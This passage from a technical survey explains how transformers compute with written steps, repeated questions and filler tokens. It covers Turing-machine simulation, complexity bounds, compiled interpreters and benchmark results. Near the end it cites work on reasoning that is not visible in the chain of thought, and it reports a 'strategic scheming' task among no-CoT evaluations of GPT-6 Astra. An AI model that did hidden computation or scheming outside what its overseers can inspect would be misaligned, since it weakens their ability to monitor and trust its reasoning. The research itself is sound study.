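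Bachmann and Nagarajan found that transformers trained this way did no better than picking an arm at random, even on new graphs of the same size as those in training. In our example, they would be right a third of the time. Transformers can follow short chains of pointers in one pass, so the failure doesn't mean that the search needs too many layers.

One remedy is to have the model write the path backwards, as 4, 9, 1, 5, so that each number takes a single lookup from the one before. Another is to hide the correct answer during training, so that the model has to predict the whole path from the prompt alone. Bachmann and Nagarajan reported that this worked for some graphs but not all.

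Arvid Frydenlund replied later in 2024 that teacher forcing is only part of the problem. He found that transformers could learn the task with teacher forcing if the examples were presented differently. For instance, it helped to train on several versions of the same graph with different goals, which emphasizes how the answer depends on the goal.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may also weaken the pressure to plan in ordinary text. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the mistake doesn't make the next prediction harder. A model trained with reinforcement learning on its own text has to continue from its mistakes, which may increase the pressure to plan.

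### Deciding what to calculate

Ordinary training can produce planning in some tasks where the text contains many decisions. Tian Ye, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues showed this in 2024 with synthetic school arithmetic problems. Each problem defines many quantities, such as the number of bags in a classroom, in terms of others, and then asks for one of them. Some quantities have nothing to do with the answer.

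A GPT-2-style model trained from scratch to write out solutions step by step solved new math problems with very few unnecessary calculations. Probes on its activations after the question but before the first step predicted almost perfectly which quantities the solution would need, so the model must already have worked backwards from the question through the definitions.

This is the kind of backward search that fails on path-star graphs. The results may differ because an arithmetic solution requires the model to choose a relevant quantity at every step, so training gives feedback on many choices rather than one. Short problems also give the model an easier version to learn first. This is a guess, since the two experiments differ in many other ways.

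Ye and colleagues found that when the model calculated a quantity it didn't need, the probe had often marked that quantity as necessary before the solution began. This suggests that the model uses the information the probe detects, though only an intervention could confirm it.

### How far ahead models look

Several groups have tried to measure how far ahead models plan by predicting later tokens from earlier activations. When Ma and Rui did this for ordinary text, their probes became less accurate with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from how common each token is. In couplets, the rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes predicted it far more accurately than tokens at that distance in ordinary text.

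A probe can predict later tokens even if the model doesn't plan. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Anyone who knows the model's place in the sequence can predict many future tokens, but the model only has to add two each time. A powerful enough probe may also compute the later token on its own from simpler information in the activations.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to compress a block of activations into one of a fixed number of codes. They then counted how often each code for the prompt occurred with each code for a later part of the text. The resulting measure doesn't require training a probe to predict a chosen answer.

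From these counts, they calculated the mutual information, the sum over all pairs of codes *a* and *b* of *p*(*a*, *b*) log[*p*(*a*, *b*)/(*p*(*a*)*p*(*b*))]. It is zero if the two codes are unrelated. With eight equally common codes, it reaches its maximum of 3 bits if each code for the prompt always occurs with its own code for the later text. Because the maximum depends on the number of codes, they compared values only within one experiment.

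They applied this measure to artificial grammars, path-finding problems and natural text, and found that the planning horizon depends on the task. When a task required planning further ahead, the activations before the answer contained information about tokens well beyond the next one, but when local grammar was enough, the information was mostly about the next few tokens. Training models to predict several tokens at once lengthened the horizon slightly.

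The activations also contained information about correct answers that the model didn't go on to write, such as another valid path. Similarly, "habit" features were active at the line break when Claude wrote "rabbit". However, mutual information is the same in both directions and is an average over many texts. Like a probe, it can show that earlier activations are related to later ones, but not that they cause them.

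## Simulating a Turing machine by writing out its steps

Running parities, shuffled cups and chains of pointers are all easier if a transformer can write down its intermediate results. Theorists have asked what other problems this makes solvable. In 1936, Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine that can carry out any computation a program can, given enough time and memory. If a transformer can write out the steps of every such machine, then writing out steps is enough to solve any problem a computer can. The remaining question is how many steps each problem takes.

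### A machine that adds one

A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each containing one symbol, and a head that sits at one cell at a time. It also has a fixed number of internal states. At each step, a table of rules uses the current state and the symbol under the head to determine which symbol to write there, which way to move the head by one cell, and which state comes next.

The following machine adds one to a binary number. It starts at the last digit, in the state "carry".

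| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 or blank | 1 | right | return |
| return | 0 | 0 | right | return |
| return | blank | blank | none | stop |

Suppose cells 1 to 4 contain 1011, which is eleven in binary. In step 1, the machine reads the 1 in cell 4, writes 0 and moves left. In step 2, it does the same in cell 3. In step 3, it reads the 0 in cell 2, writes 1 and moves right. The tape now contains 1100, which is twelve, and the head returns to the right-hand end.

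A transformer that simulates this machine writes one token per step to record the new state, the symbol written and the move. It doesn't have to copy out the tape after every step.

| Step | Head at cell | Symbol read | Token | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | carry, 0, left | 1010 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | carry, 0, left | 1000 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | return, 1, right | 1100 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | return, 0, right | 1100 |
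| 5 | 4 | 0 | return, 0, right | 1100 |
| 6 | 5 | blank | stop | 1100 |

With two working states, three symbols and two directions, 12 different tokens and a "stop" token are enough, however long the number is.

### Recovering the tape in one pass

To write the token for step 4, the transformer needs the current state and the symbol under the head. The last token gives the state, but the text doesn't record the head's position or the current tape. *Transformers with intermediate steps*, a chapter from a 2024 university course, explains how one forward pass can recover the symbol.

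The transformer first adds up the moves, counting left as −1 and right as +1. After three steps the total is −1, so the tape head, which started at cell 4, is now at cell 3. An attention head computes an average, not a sum, so another layer has to undo the division, as in the construction for brackets.

The transformer must then find the last symbol written in cell 3. At the position of each written token, it has already computed which cell that token changed. When looking for cell *h*, an attention head gives a write to cell *c* the score *c*(2*h* − *c*). This equals *h*² − (*h* − *c*)², so it is highest when *c* = *h*. For cell 3, the tokens from steps 1, 2 and 3 score 8, 9 and 8. The head therefore copies the 0 from step 2, which replaced the 1 that the prompt has in that cell. A feed-forward block then applies the rule for "return" and 0.

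If the machine has written in a cell several times, only the latest symbol counts. The score therefore includes an extra term that grows with position but never exceeds ½. This term gives the latest write in a cell a higher score than earlier writes there. It is too small to put a write in another cell first, because writes in the right cell lead all others by at least 1. If the machine has never written in the cell, the transformer takes the symbol from the prompt, or a blank if the cell lies beyond the input.

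This lookup is the hard part of the simulation, and precomputation lets it fit into a fixed number of layers. The written tokens record every change to the tape. At each token's position, the model computes which cell changed before any later step uses that information. The same layers can then find the change a million steps later.

### From unlimited steps to a scale

In 2019, Jorge Pérez and colleagues gave the first proof that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that for every Turing machine there is a transformer that simulates it. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes their work as the foundation for many later proofs. They also used one written step per machine step. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they read a program from the tape and run it, so a transformer that simulates one can run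 every program with a single set of weights.

Pérez and colleagues allowed unlimited written steps and unlimited precision, and used attention scores other than the usual dot products. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) adapted the construction to a more realistic model and worked out what a transformer can do with a limited number of steps.

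| Tokens written for an input of length *n* | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| about log *n* | only problems in L |
| about *n* | every regular language, and everything a Turing machine can solve in about *n* steps |
| polynomial in *n* | exactly the problems in P |

According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, later work lowered the limit for log *n* tokens from L to TC0, so writing that many tokens doesn't take the transformer out of the class it started in. There are few enough possible texts of that length for a circuit to check them all. With two symbols and an input of 1,024 tokens, a text of ten tokens can be only one of 1,024 strings. The circuit can contain a separate part for each string, which checks whether the transformer would write every token in it. The parts work in parallel, and the circuit takes the answer from the only string that passes.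 A text as long as the input has 2¹⁰²⁴ possibilities, too many for this method.

With about *n* tokens, a transformer can write the state of a finite automaton after each input symbol, as it does for the running parity, so it can solve even the S₅ word problem. But Merrill and Sabharwal proved that about *n* tokens can be enough for every context-free language only if these languages can be parsed in about *n*² time, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the best known algorithms are slower.

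The result for P must be proved in both directions. A Turing machine that solves a problem in P takes a polynomial number of steps, and the transformer can write one token for each. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run the transformer in polynomial time if the transformer writes a polynomial number of tokens, *t*. The transformer makes about *n* + *t* passes, each of which compares a position with at most *n* + *t* others, so the total is about (*n* + *t*)² operations on short numbers. A polynomial number can still be far too large in practice. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, *n*² is already a million.

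These results depend on four assumptions about the transformer. Its numbers have on the order of log(*n* + *t*) bits. Each head divides its attention equally among the positions tied for the highest score. A position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself. The transformer can apply layer normalisation to selected entries of a vector, whereas ordinary models apply it to the whole vector. The last three assumptions matter only for simulating a machine, since the limits on what transformers can do hold without them.

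Merrill and Sabharwal use layer normalisation to compare cells. Averaging the moves might give cell 3 as 3/8 at position 8 and as 3/20 at position 20, and the transformer has to treat both as the same cell. It normalises the vector (*x*, *y*, −*x*, −*y*), where *x* is the average and *y* is 1 divided by the position. Normalising removes any common factor, so 3/8 and 1/8 give the same result as 3/20 and 1/20. The dot product of two normalised vectors is 1 if the cells are the same and less than 1 if they differ.

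The margin is very small, however. The dot product is about 0.997 for cells 3 and 4, and for cells 1,000 and 1,001 it is about 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1. Hard attention still selects the highest score. A softmax head would have to multiply the scores by trillions to do the same, and single-precision numbers can't represent the difference.

### Circuits, sums and tables

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, measured the power of written steps by comparing transformers to circuits. Their transformers store each number in a fixed number of bits, as real models do. Such a transformer still can't solve problems outside AC0 if it writes only about log *n* tokens. With *T* tokens and vectors whose length grows with log *n*, it can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can. Each token gives the output of one gate, so the transformer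 only needs to look up that gate's inputs among the earlier tokens.

The circuits can be different for every input length, and so can the transformer's weights. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can therefore solve every problem in P and some outside it, including some that no program can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses one set of weights for all lengths, but its numbers need more bits as the text grows.

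Li and colleagues trained transformers on four tasks, with and without written steps. One was adding numbers modulo a fixed number, which is easy to do in parallel. The other three were combining permutations, squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a circuit. Without written steps, the transformers needed many layers for the other three tasks or failed completely. With written steps, they succeeded once they had more than a small number of layers.

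Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied calculations in the form in which people write them. To keep every number to one token, they used arithmetic modulo a prime. Modulo 7, for example, a transformer could work out (2 + 3) × (6 − 4) by writing:

- 5 × (6 − 4)
- 5 × 2
- 3

Each line does one operation and copies the rest. Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer with five layers and five heads per layer can write such solutions for expressions of any length, and that four layers are enough for systems of linear equations. If TC0 and NC1 are different, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't give the answers directly unless its width grows faster than any polynomial. A recurrent network of fixed size can't write these solutions, whereas a transformer can use attention to copy from the line above.

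The result extends to dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by filling in a table of smaller ones. An example is edit distance, the smallest number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one word into another. Each entry in the table is the edit distance between the beginning of one word and the beginning of the other, and it depends on three neighbouring entries. For two words of 20 letters, a transformer can write about 400 entries in order, looking up three earlier ones for each.

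In their experiments on arithmetic, equations, edit distance and one other dynamic programming problem, transformers that answered directly were mostly less than 60% accurate. Transformers trained on enough solutions written out step by step could solve all four tasks and also did well on inputs longer than those in training.

### How few tokens are enough

The constructions so far show that a certain number of tokens is enough, but a shorter text might also be enough. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that several problems need a text at least roughly as long as the input. In the transformers they studied, each attention head copies from a single position, as in Hahn's proof about PARITY.

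Hahn's method sets some input bits so that each activation depends on at most a constant number *c* of the rest. Written tokens could still carry information about any bit to later positions, so Amiri and colleagues set more bits until the written text is fixed. With *L* layers and *H* heads, this takes at most *cHL* bits per written token.

Suppose the input has a million bits, *cHL* is 100 and the transformer writes 1,000 tokens. Setting at most 100,000 further bits then fixes every written token and the answer, while most of the input is still free. Such a transformer cannot compute PARITY, because PARITY depends on every bit. To compute it, the number of written tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input length.

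The same argument covers three other problems. The table gives the growth rates, leaving out constant factors.

| Problem | Tokens needed | Shortest known method |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of *N* bits | *N* | *N* (the running parity) |
| Product of two *N*-digit binary numbers | *N* | *N* log *N* (Fourier transform) |
| Median of *N* numbers | *N* | *N* (listing the smaller half in order) |
| Path between two points in a directed graph with *E* links and *V* points | *E* log *V* | *E* log *V* (breadth-first search) |

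The bound for multiplication holds even for computing just the middle digit of the product, which depends on almost all the digits of both numbers. The method taught in school takes about *N*² steps, or a million for 1,000-digit numbers, whereas *N* log₂ *N* is about 10,000. Addition needs no written steps, because it is in AC0. For a regular language, a hard-attention transformer needs either no written steps or a number proportional to the input's length.

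Amiri and colleagues also tested how many of the written steps trained transformers can skip. On strings of up to 500 bits, they kept only every second running parity, or every third, and so on. The networks could advance about three bits per token, but not many more. When computing the median, they sometimes failed even if only every second step was left out. On directed graphs with 5 to 35 points, networks that wrote out the search were always right, while networks that wrote no steps did no better than chance on all but the smallest graphs.

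The theorem doesn't carry over directly to softmax attention, because softmax networks designed by hand can compute PARITY with no written tokens, although training doesn't find such networks for long strings. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether any of the four problems has a text much shorter than the input that softmax transformers can both use and learn to write.

Even for hard attention, the bounds apply to the most difficult input of each length and don't rule out shorter texts for typical inputs. They also give little information about exact token counts. With a limit *c* as large as in Hahn's original proof, the argument allows very short texts for any realistic input.

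### Counting instead of looking up

The small margins between cells also make it hard to prove that softmax transformers are Turing-complete. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) report in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that all earlier proofs relied on hard attention to find the right cell. Their own proof avoids this lookup by simulating a different machine.

A counter machine stores whole numbers in a few counters instead of using a tape. Each rule tests whether certain counters are zero or positive, then adds fixed amounts to them. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that such machines can compute everything a Turing machine can. They suit softmax because a counter's value depends on how often each rule has been applied, not on the order. If the transformer writes a token for every rule it applies, it can work out the counters' values by counting tokens.

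A counter machine can decide whether 10110101 has an even number of ones by starting at 5, the number of ones, and subtracting 2 while the counter is positive. The transformer writes a "subtract 2" token three times, which brings the counter to −1. No rule applies there, so the machine rejects the string. With four ones, the counter would reach zero after two tokens and the machine would accept.

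Jiang and colleagues proved that counting is enough if the order of the input symbols doesn't matter. If the order does matter, the transformer also needs position encodings that depend on pairs of positions. The researchers also trained transformers to write out the steps of counter machines for five arithmetic problems, such as recognising primes. In unary notation, five is "aaaaa". The table gives the range of accuracies across the problems.

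| Notation | Lengths 1–100, as in training | Lengths 101–200 | Lengths 201–300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unary, no position encodings | 99.9–100% | 99.96–100% | 99.7–100% |
| Binary, with the special encodings | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Binary, without them | 64–95% | 0.02–0.4% | 0% |

So the networks learned methods that work well beyond the training lengths, as the theory predicts, and failed where it predicts failure.

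But the general construction is extremely slow. To get a binary string into a counter, the transformer writes filler symbols until the length of the whole text, written in binary, encodes the string. This takes more than two million tokens for a 20-bit string, and each further bit doubles that, so the experiments can't have tested this procedure on strings of 100 bits or more. Jiang and colleagues settled whether softmax transformers can compute everything in principle, but left open how many steps they need.

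### More layers instead of more tokens

Extra steps can also come from running the same layers again before the model outputs anything. In such a looped transformer, each loop updates the vectors at all positions. Without a causal mask, each position can store one cell of a Turing machine's tape and overwrite it, so the model doesn't need to search for the last write. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026), Giannou and colleagues showed in 2023 that looped transformers can carry out any polynomial-time computation. Giannou and colleagues described them as programmable computers.

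Xu and Sato compared loops with written tokens by treating a computation as a graph of operations that use earlier results. A chain of thought records one result per token, so the number of tokens it needs grows with the number of operations. The number of loops grows only with the length of the longest sequence of operations in which each depends on the one before. For example, to add 1,024 numbers in pairs, a chain of thought writes 1,023 sums, but a looped transformer can do each round of additions in parallel and needs about ten loops.

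They also proved that a transformer with about log *n* loops can solve exactly the problems in TC1, a class like TC0 except that circuit depth may grow with log *n*. A transformer that writes about log *n* tokens instead can't get beyond TC0, however it uses them. Looping has this advantage at every power of log *n*, provided that the corresponding classes are different, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

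The advantage requires very wide networks. In Xu and Sato's construction, the length of the vectors grows with the size of the circuit, so the vectors need on the order of a million entries for a circuit with a million gates. Each loop also recomputes every position in the text, while writing a token requires computing only one new position. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is similar anyway, because a processor that writes one token at a time spends most of its time fetching data from memory.

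Randomness gives a chain of thought one advantage over a looped transformer. A model can choose each token at random according to its probabilities, and use random samples to estimate quantities that are too hard to calculate exactly, such as the number of ways to satisfy a set of constraints. Xu and Sato proved that a chain of thought can make such estimates in some cases where a looped transformer can't find the exact count. But they compared it with loops that make no random choices, so the advantage may come more from randomness than from writing out steps.

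### Programs compiled into weights

Turing machines are a poor model of a modern computer, because the head can only reach a distant cell by moving one cell at a time. In a word RAM, a more realistic model, each step can access any memory cell by its address, and each cell holds a word of *w* bits. A step can therefore change a whole word, which is too much to record in one token from a small vocabulary.

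*Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) gives a construction that writes on the order of *w* tokens per step, where *w* is the number of bits in a word. Each record of a change consists of a *w*-bit address, a *w*-bit value and three markers, which comes to 67 tokens for 32-bit words. Multiplication, division and remainders take on the order of *w*² tokens, because the transformer splits them into *w* smaller steps. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) similarly shows that *t* steps and an output of *m* words take on the order of (*t* + *m*)*w* tokens.

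Some developers have built such machines. On 11 March 2026, the company Percepta announced that it had compiled an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, into a transformer's weights. The interpreter runs WebAssembly, a simple language into which programmers can translate C and many other languages. In Percepta's example, the model works out 3 + 5 by writing a line for each instruction. A line contains a 32-bit number as four bytes and a bookkeeping marker, so it takes five tokens if each byte is one token.

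Long programs make the lookup slow, since an ordinary attention head at the millionth token compares it with all the tokens before it. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes how Percepta gives each head queries and keys with only two entries and places the keys on a parabola. If address *a* has the key (2*a*, −*a*²) and a search for address *h* has the query (*h*, 1), the score is *a*(2*h* − *a*), the same formula as in the search for a tape cell. Because the keys lie on a parabola, the head can find the highest score without checking every key. The number of comparisons grows with log *t* for *t* tokens, which is about 20 for a million tokens. Percepta claims that its model can execute millions of correct steps in seconds.

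*Loom* (2026) instead describes a compiled computer that runs in a loop, executing one instruction per forward pass until the program ends. A compiler translates programs written in a subset of C into its instructions. One version has room for 928 instructions and 64 items of data, and only about 8,000 nonzero weights. On every program tested, it gave the same results as an ordinary interpreter for the same instructions.

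| Design | Machine | Tokens per machine step |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Turing machine | 1 |
| *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* | word RAM | on the order of *w*, or *w*² for multiplication and division |
| Percepta | WebAssembly interpreter | apparently 5 in the published example |
| *Loom* | small processor | one forward pass per instruction, in a loop |

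*LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists two projects, QwenPU and Qwenputer, that compile a processor into Qwen3.5-4B, an existing open language model. The paper's own method compiles a small trained network into extra layers of a larger model, and the small network's output enters the text as ordinary tokens.

People or compilers chose the weights in all these designs, so the designs don't show that training would produce anything similar. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) provides some evidence that it can. The researchers trained a standard transformer to predict the next token in the traces of randomly generated programs in MicroPy, a small programming language. The model then executed new human-written programs, and every token it wrote was correct. The human-written programs used some operations, such as conditional statements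 and variable lookups, more often than the training programs did. The model can run only MicroPy programs, and only within a fixed context window.

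## Adding filler tokens or repeating the question

A filler token, such as a dot, is the same for every question, so unlike a written step, it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. It only adds a column to the grid, which gives the model more room to compute in parallel.

For example, 500 dots give a 32-layer model 16,000 extra cells, but any chain of dependent steps still has to fit into 32 layers. Dots are fast, though, because the model can process all 500 in one forward pass.

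### Checking every triple at once

Extra columns should help most with problems that have many independent parts. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) uses one such problem, 3SUM, which is to decide whether any three inputs in a list add up to zero. In this version, each input is a short row of digits. We add the digits in each place separately and keep only the last digit of each sum, so 10 counts as 0.

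Suppose the inputs are A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13. The first digits of B, C and D add up to 10, and so do the second digits, so the answer is yes. A list of 12 inputs has 220 triples to check, and a list of 100 has 161,700. Attention compares positions only in pairs, so a single layer has no direct way to check triples.

A three-layer transformer can check whether any three inputs sum to zero if it has one filler dot for each pair of inputs. At each dot, layer 1 adds the pair, and layer 2 checks whether a third input would bring the sum to zero.

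| Dot | Pair | Sum (layer 1) | Input that would give zero | Match in the list (layer 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 70 | 30 | none |
| 2 | A, C | 27 | 83 | none |
| 3 | A, D | 18 | 92 | none |
| 4 | B, C | 97 | 13 | D |
| 5 | B, D | 88 | 22 | C |
| 6 | C, D | 35 | 75 | B |

In layer 3, the position that produces the answer checks whether any dot found a match. A list of 100 inputs needs 4,950 dots but still only three layers.

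Dots can't replace written steps for the shuffled cups. Each round of combining shuffles in pairs needs the results of the round before, so adding dots doesn't reduce the number of rounds.

### Training a network to use the dots

Pfau and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on 10 million 3SUM problems, with three digits per input. The transformers learned to solve lists of six inputs with or without filler dots. With 12 inputs, they were right 100% of the time with dots and 66% without, which is close to guessing. The transformers without dots had trained for five times as long.

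To check that the dots contributed to the computation, the researchers froze a network trained on lists of 14 inputs and retrained only its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of the original 184. That is about 110 dots, roughly what we would expect, because 14 inputs form only 91 pairs. On an easier version of the task that the network could solve without dots, 2% of them were enough.

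The networks learned this only with the help of written-out chains of thought, which replaced the dots in half of their training sequences. These listed the sums of all the pairs in a fixed order, the same calculation that the networks have to do while processing the dots. Networks trained only on sequences with dots reached about 71% on lists of 14, no better than networks without dots.

Training on a more natural chain of thought didn't help either. In this version, the text checked triples in one digit, then checked the next digit only for those that worked. Eight of nine networks trained this way gained nothing from dots. Each step depended on the result of an earlier one, so the text didn't demonstrate a method the model could carry out in parallel across the dots. Most written reasoning has this form, which may be why ordinary text doesn't easily teach a model to use fillers.

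### What filler tokens add in theory

Filler tokens can't take a fixed-depth transformer beyond TC0. If we add *n*³ dots to a prompt of *n* tokens, the total length is still polynomial in *n*, so the circuit that simulates the transformer still has constant depth and polynomial size. Theorists therefore asked whether filler tokens let transformers solve everything in TC0.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) gave the first proof that filler tokens increase what a transformer can compute. "Pause token" is another name for a filler token, often a special symbol that the model learns in training. With a fixed number of bits per number, transformers of fixed depth and logarithmic width can solve only some of the problems in AC0. Adding polynomially many pause tokens lets them solve all of AC0. With about log *n* bits per number,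 pause tokens raise the limit to all of TC0. London and Kanade also found that two-layer transformers with a causal mask could learn parity with pause tokens but apparently not without them.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves the match with TC0 for a single set of weights that works at every input length. The proof uses a logic that describes exactly the problems in TC0. Statements in this logic are about positions in the input. One example is "there are positions *i*, *j* and *k* whose inputs add up to zero". Statements can also include "for most pairs of positions".

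A statement with three variables needs *n*³ fillers, one for every choice of *i*, *j* and *k*. Each filler evaluates the innermost part of the statement for its choice. To handle "there is a *k*", a filler attends to all the fillers with the same *i* and *j* and checks whether the condition holds for any of them. Each level of the statement takes one layer, so the number of layers doesn't depend on input length. The general method can be wasteful, since for 3SUM with 100 inputs it uses a million fillers instead of 4,950.

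Looping adds depth to a transformer, which filler tokens do not. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens and about log *n* loops can solve exactly the problems in TC1. Xu and Sato's looped transformers reached the same class using very wide vectors instead of filler tokens.

These results assume a particular kind of attention and numerical precision, so they might not hold for other designs. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) varied these assumptions in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* and found that only depth and precision make a difference. AC1 in the table is like AC0, except that its circuit depth grows with log *n*.

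| | Fixed number of bits per number | About log *n* bits or more per number |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of layers | AC0 | TC0 |
| A block repeated about log *n* times | AC1 | TC1 |

Softmax and average-hard attention give the same classes, as do narrow and wide vectors. The only condition is that each position has at least about log *n* bits in total, the minimum needed to tell *n* positions apart. It is less clear which column describes a real model, because a 16-bit number has a fixed size but can distinguish 65,536 positions, more than many prompts contain.

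### A second copy of the question

Repeating the question gets around part of the causal mask, because every word in the second copy can read the whole of the first.

The chain of pointers shows how repetition can save layers. In the unfavourable order, where A comes before D and D before G, the question's position had to make all six hops itself. Suppose the prompt instead gives the table three times before the question. In layer 1, A's position in the second copy reads D's entry in the first copy, which gives it the two-hop jump from A to G. In layer 2, the third copy uses the two-hop jumps from the second copy to compute four-hop jumps, such as the one from G to H. The question's position can then get from A to G in layer 2 and from G to H in layer 3, so it needs three layers instead of six.

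The third copy is necessary because A also comes before G in the second copy and can't read G's jump there. Merrill and Sabharwal prove more generally that a network with a mask can imitate an *L*-layer network without one by using the same number of layers and *L* extra blocks, each as long as the input. Each block reads the one before it. For 32 layers and a 1,000-token prompt, that is 32,000 extra tokens, so repeating the prompt once restores only a small part of what the mask takes away.

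The extra blocks in this proof are blank, so dots could in principle replace a repeated question. But repeating a word makes its meaning available at the bottom layer, whereas the model must first use attention to copy that information to a dot's position.

Pfau and colleagues tested repetition in their second task, in which the model counts the pairs that add up to zero in a list of disguised numbers. The disguise shifts each digit by some amount, and only the last token of the problem specifies which of ten sets of shifts to undo. The model therefore can't decode the numbers at the positions where they first appear. As filler, the researchers repeated the disguised numbers after the last token, so the model could decode each number at its second position. The table gives the best of five runs.

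| What comes before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7% |
| The disguised numbers again | 93.6% |
| A chain of thought with the decoded numbers | 95.1% |

Repetition provided about 90% of the benefit of a chain of thought, although it added no information. A question at the end of a long document creates the same difficulty. Putting the question first avoids this difficulty, just as giving the years first would in Chen and colleagues' task.

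Fillers also have to come after the question to help compute its answer. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that two large models benefited from fillers between the question and the answer but not from fillers before the question.

These results concern small trained networks and fillers without content. For large models, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ryan Greenblatt that repeating the question helped recent models with no special training. The gain could come from access to later words in the question, from extra positions or from both. Separating these effects would require comparing repetition with the same number of meaningless tokens.

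### Filler tokens in large language models

In an early test in 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain of thought of large commercial models with dots and found no benefit. Pfau and colleagues report that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with and without filler tokens on common tests of knowledge and mathematics. Sachin Goyal and colleagues got better results with pause tokens when they included them in pretraining, but mixed results when they added them only in fine-tuning.

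Later tests found gains in models not trained to use fillers. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) tested open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with spaces, dots and other characters inserted. The smallest model gained up to 12.4 percentage points, and larger ones gained less. The 12.4-point gain was the largest among many combinations of filler character and filler count, so it probably overstates the typical benefit. With more than about a thousand fillers, accuracy fell to between 20% and 30% in almost every case, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On mathematics problems, fillers worked better before the word "Answer:" than after it, where the model tends to continue the row of fillers.

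Greenblatt found gains in much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.5. According to Brauer and colleagues, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%.

In July 2026, Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and on multiplication of four-digit numbers. Each prompt included ten solved examples. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 came before every answer. The table gives accuracy without and with these fillers for seven of the models.

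| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

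Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic, the most of any model. But its interface doesn't let researchers insert fillers into its reply, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that this may have biased the comparison.

More room to compute can't be the only reason for such gains, because some meaningless sequences work much better than others. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, including digits of pi, animal names and Fibonacci numbers. For Qwen3, the sequences that helped most without solved examples did harm with ten examples, and vice versa. For another Qwen model, lists of words lowered accuracy on multiplication from about 90% to nearly zero, because the model wrote long answers instead of short ones.

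They also stopped Qwen3's fillers from attending to anything earlier in the prompt. The gain remained on multiplication without solved examples. Those fillers had no access to the numbers, so they can't have computed any part of the product. They may have helped by changing where the model attends or by moving the answer to a later position.

### Fillers and GPT-6 Astra

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) measured how counting tokens changed Astra's accuracy, corrected for guessing, on nine tasks that Astra answered with no written reasoning. The table shows seven of these tasks.

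| Task | Accuracy without fillers | 10 fillers | 100 fillers | 500 fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.1% | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 89.4% | 0.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 |
| Hash | 20.4% | +1.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 |
| Causal reasoning | 99.9% | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Chains of lookups | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Beliefs of characters in a story | 99.0% | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
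| Strategic scheming, numerical answers | 92.5% | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 |

On competition mathematics, 500 fillers eliminated about half of Astra's errors, and another 500 brought no further gain. Three of the tasks show no change because Astra was already almost perfect without fillers, so we can't tell from them whether fillers help with lookups or with reasoning about beliefs. The Hash task had plenty of room for improvement, but 1,000 fillers added only 4.5 points.

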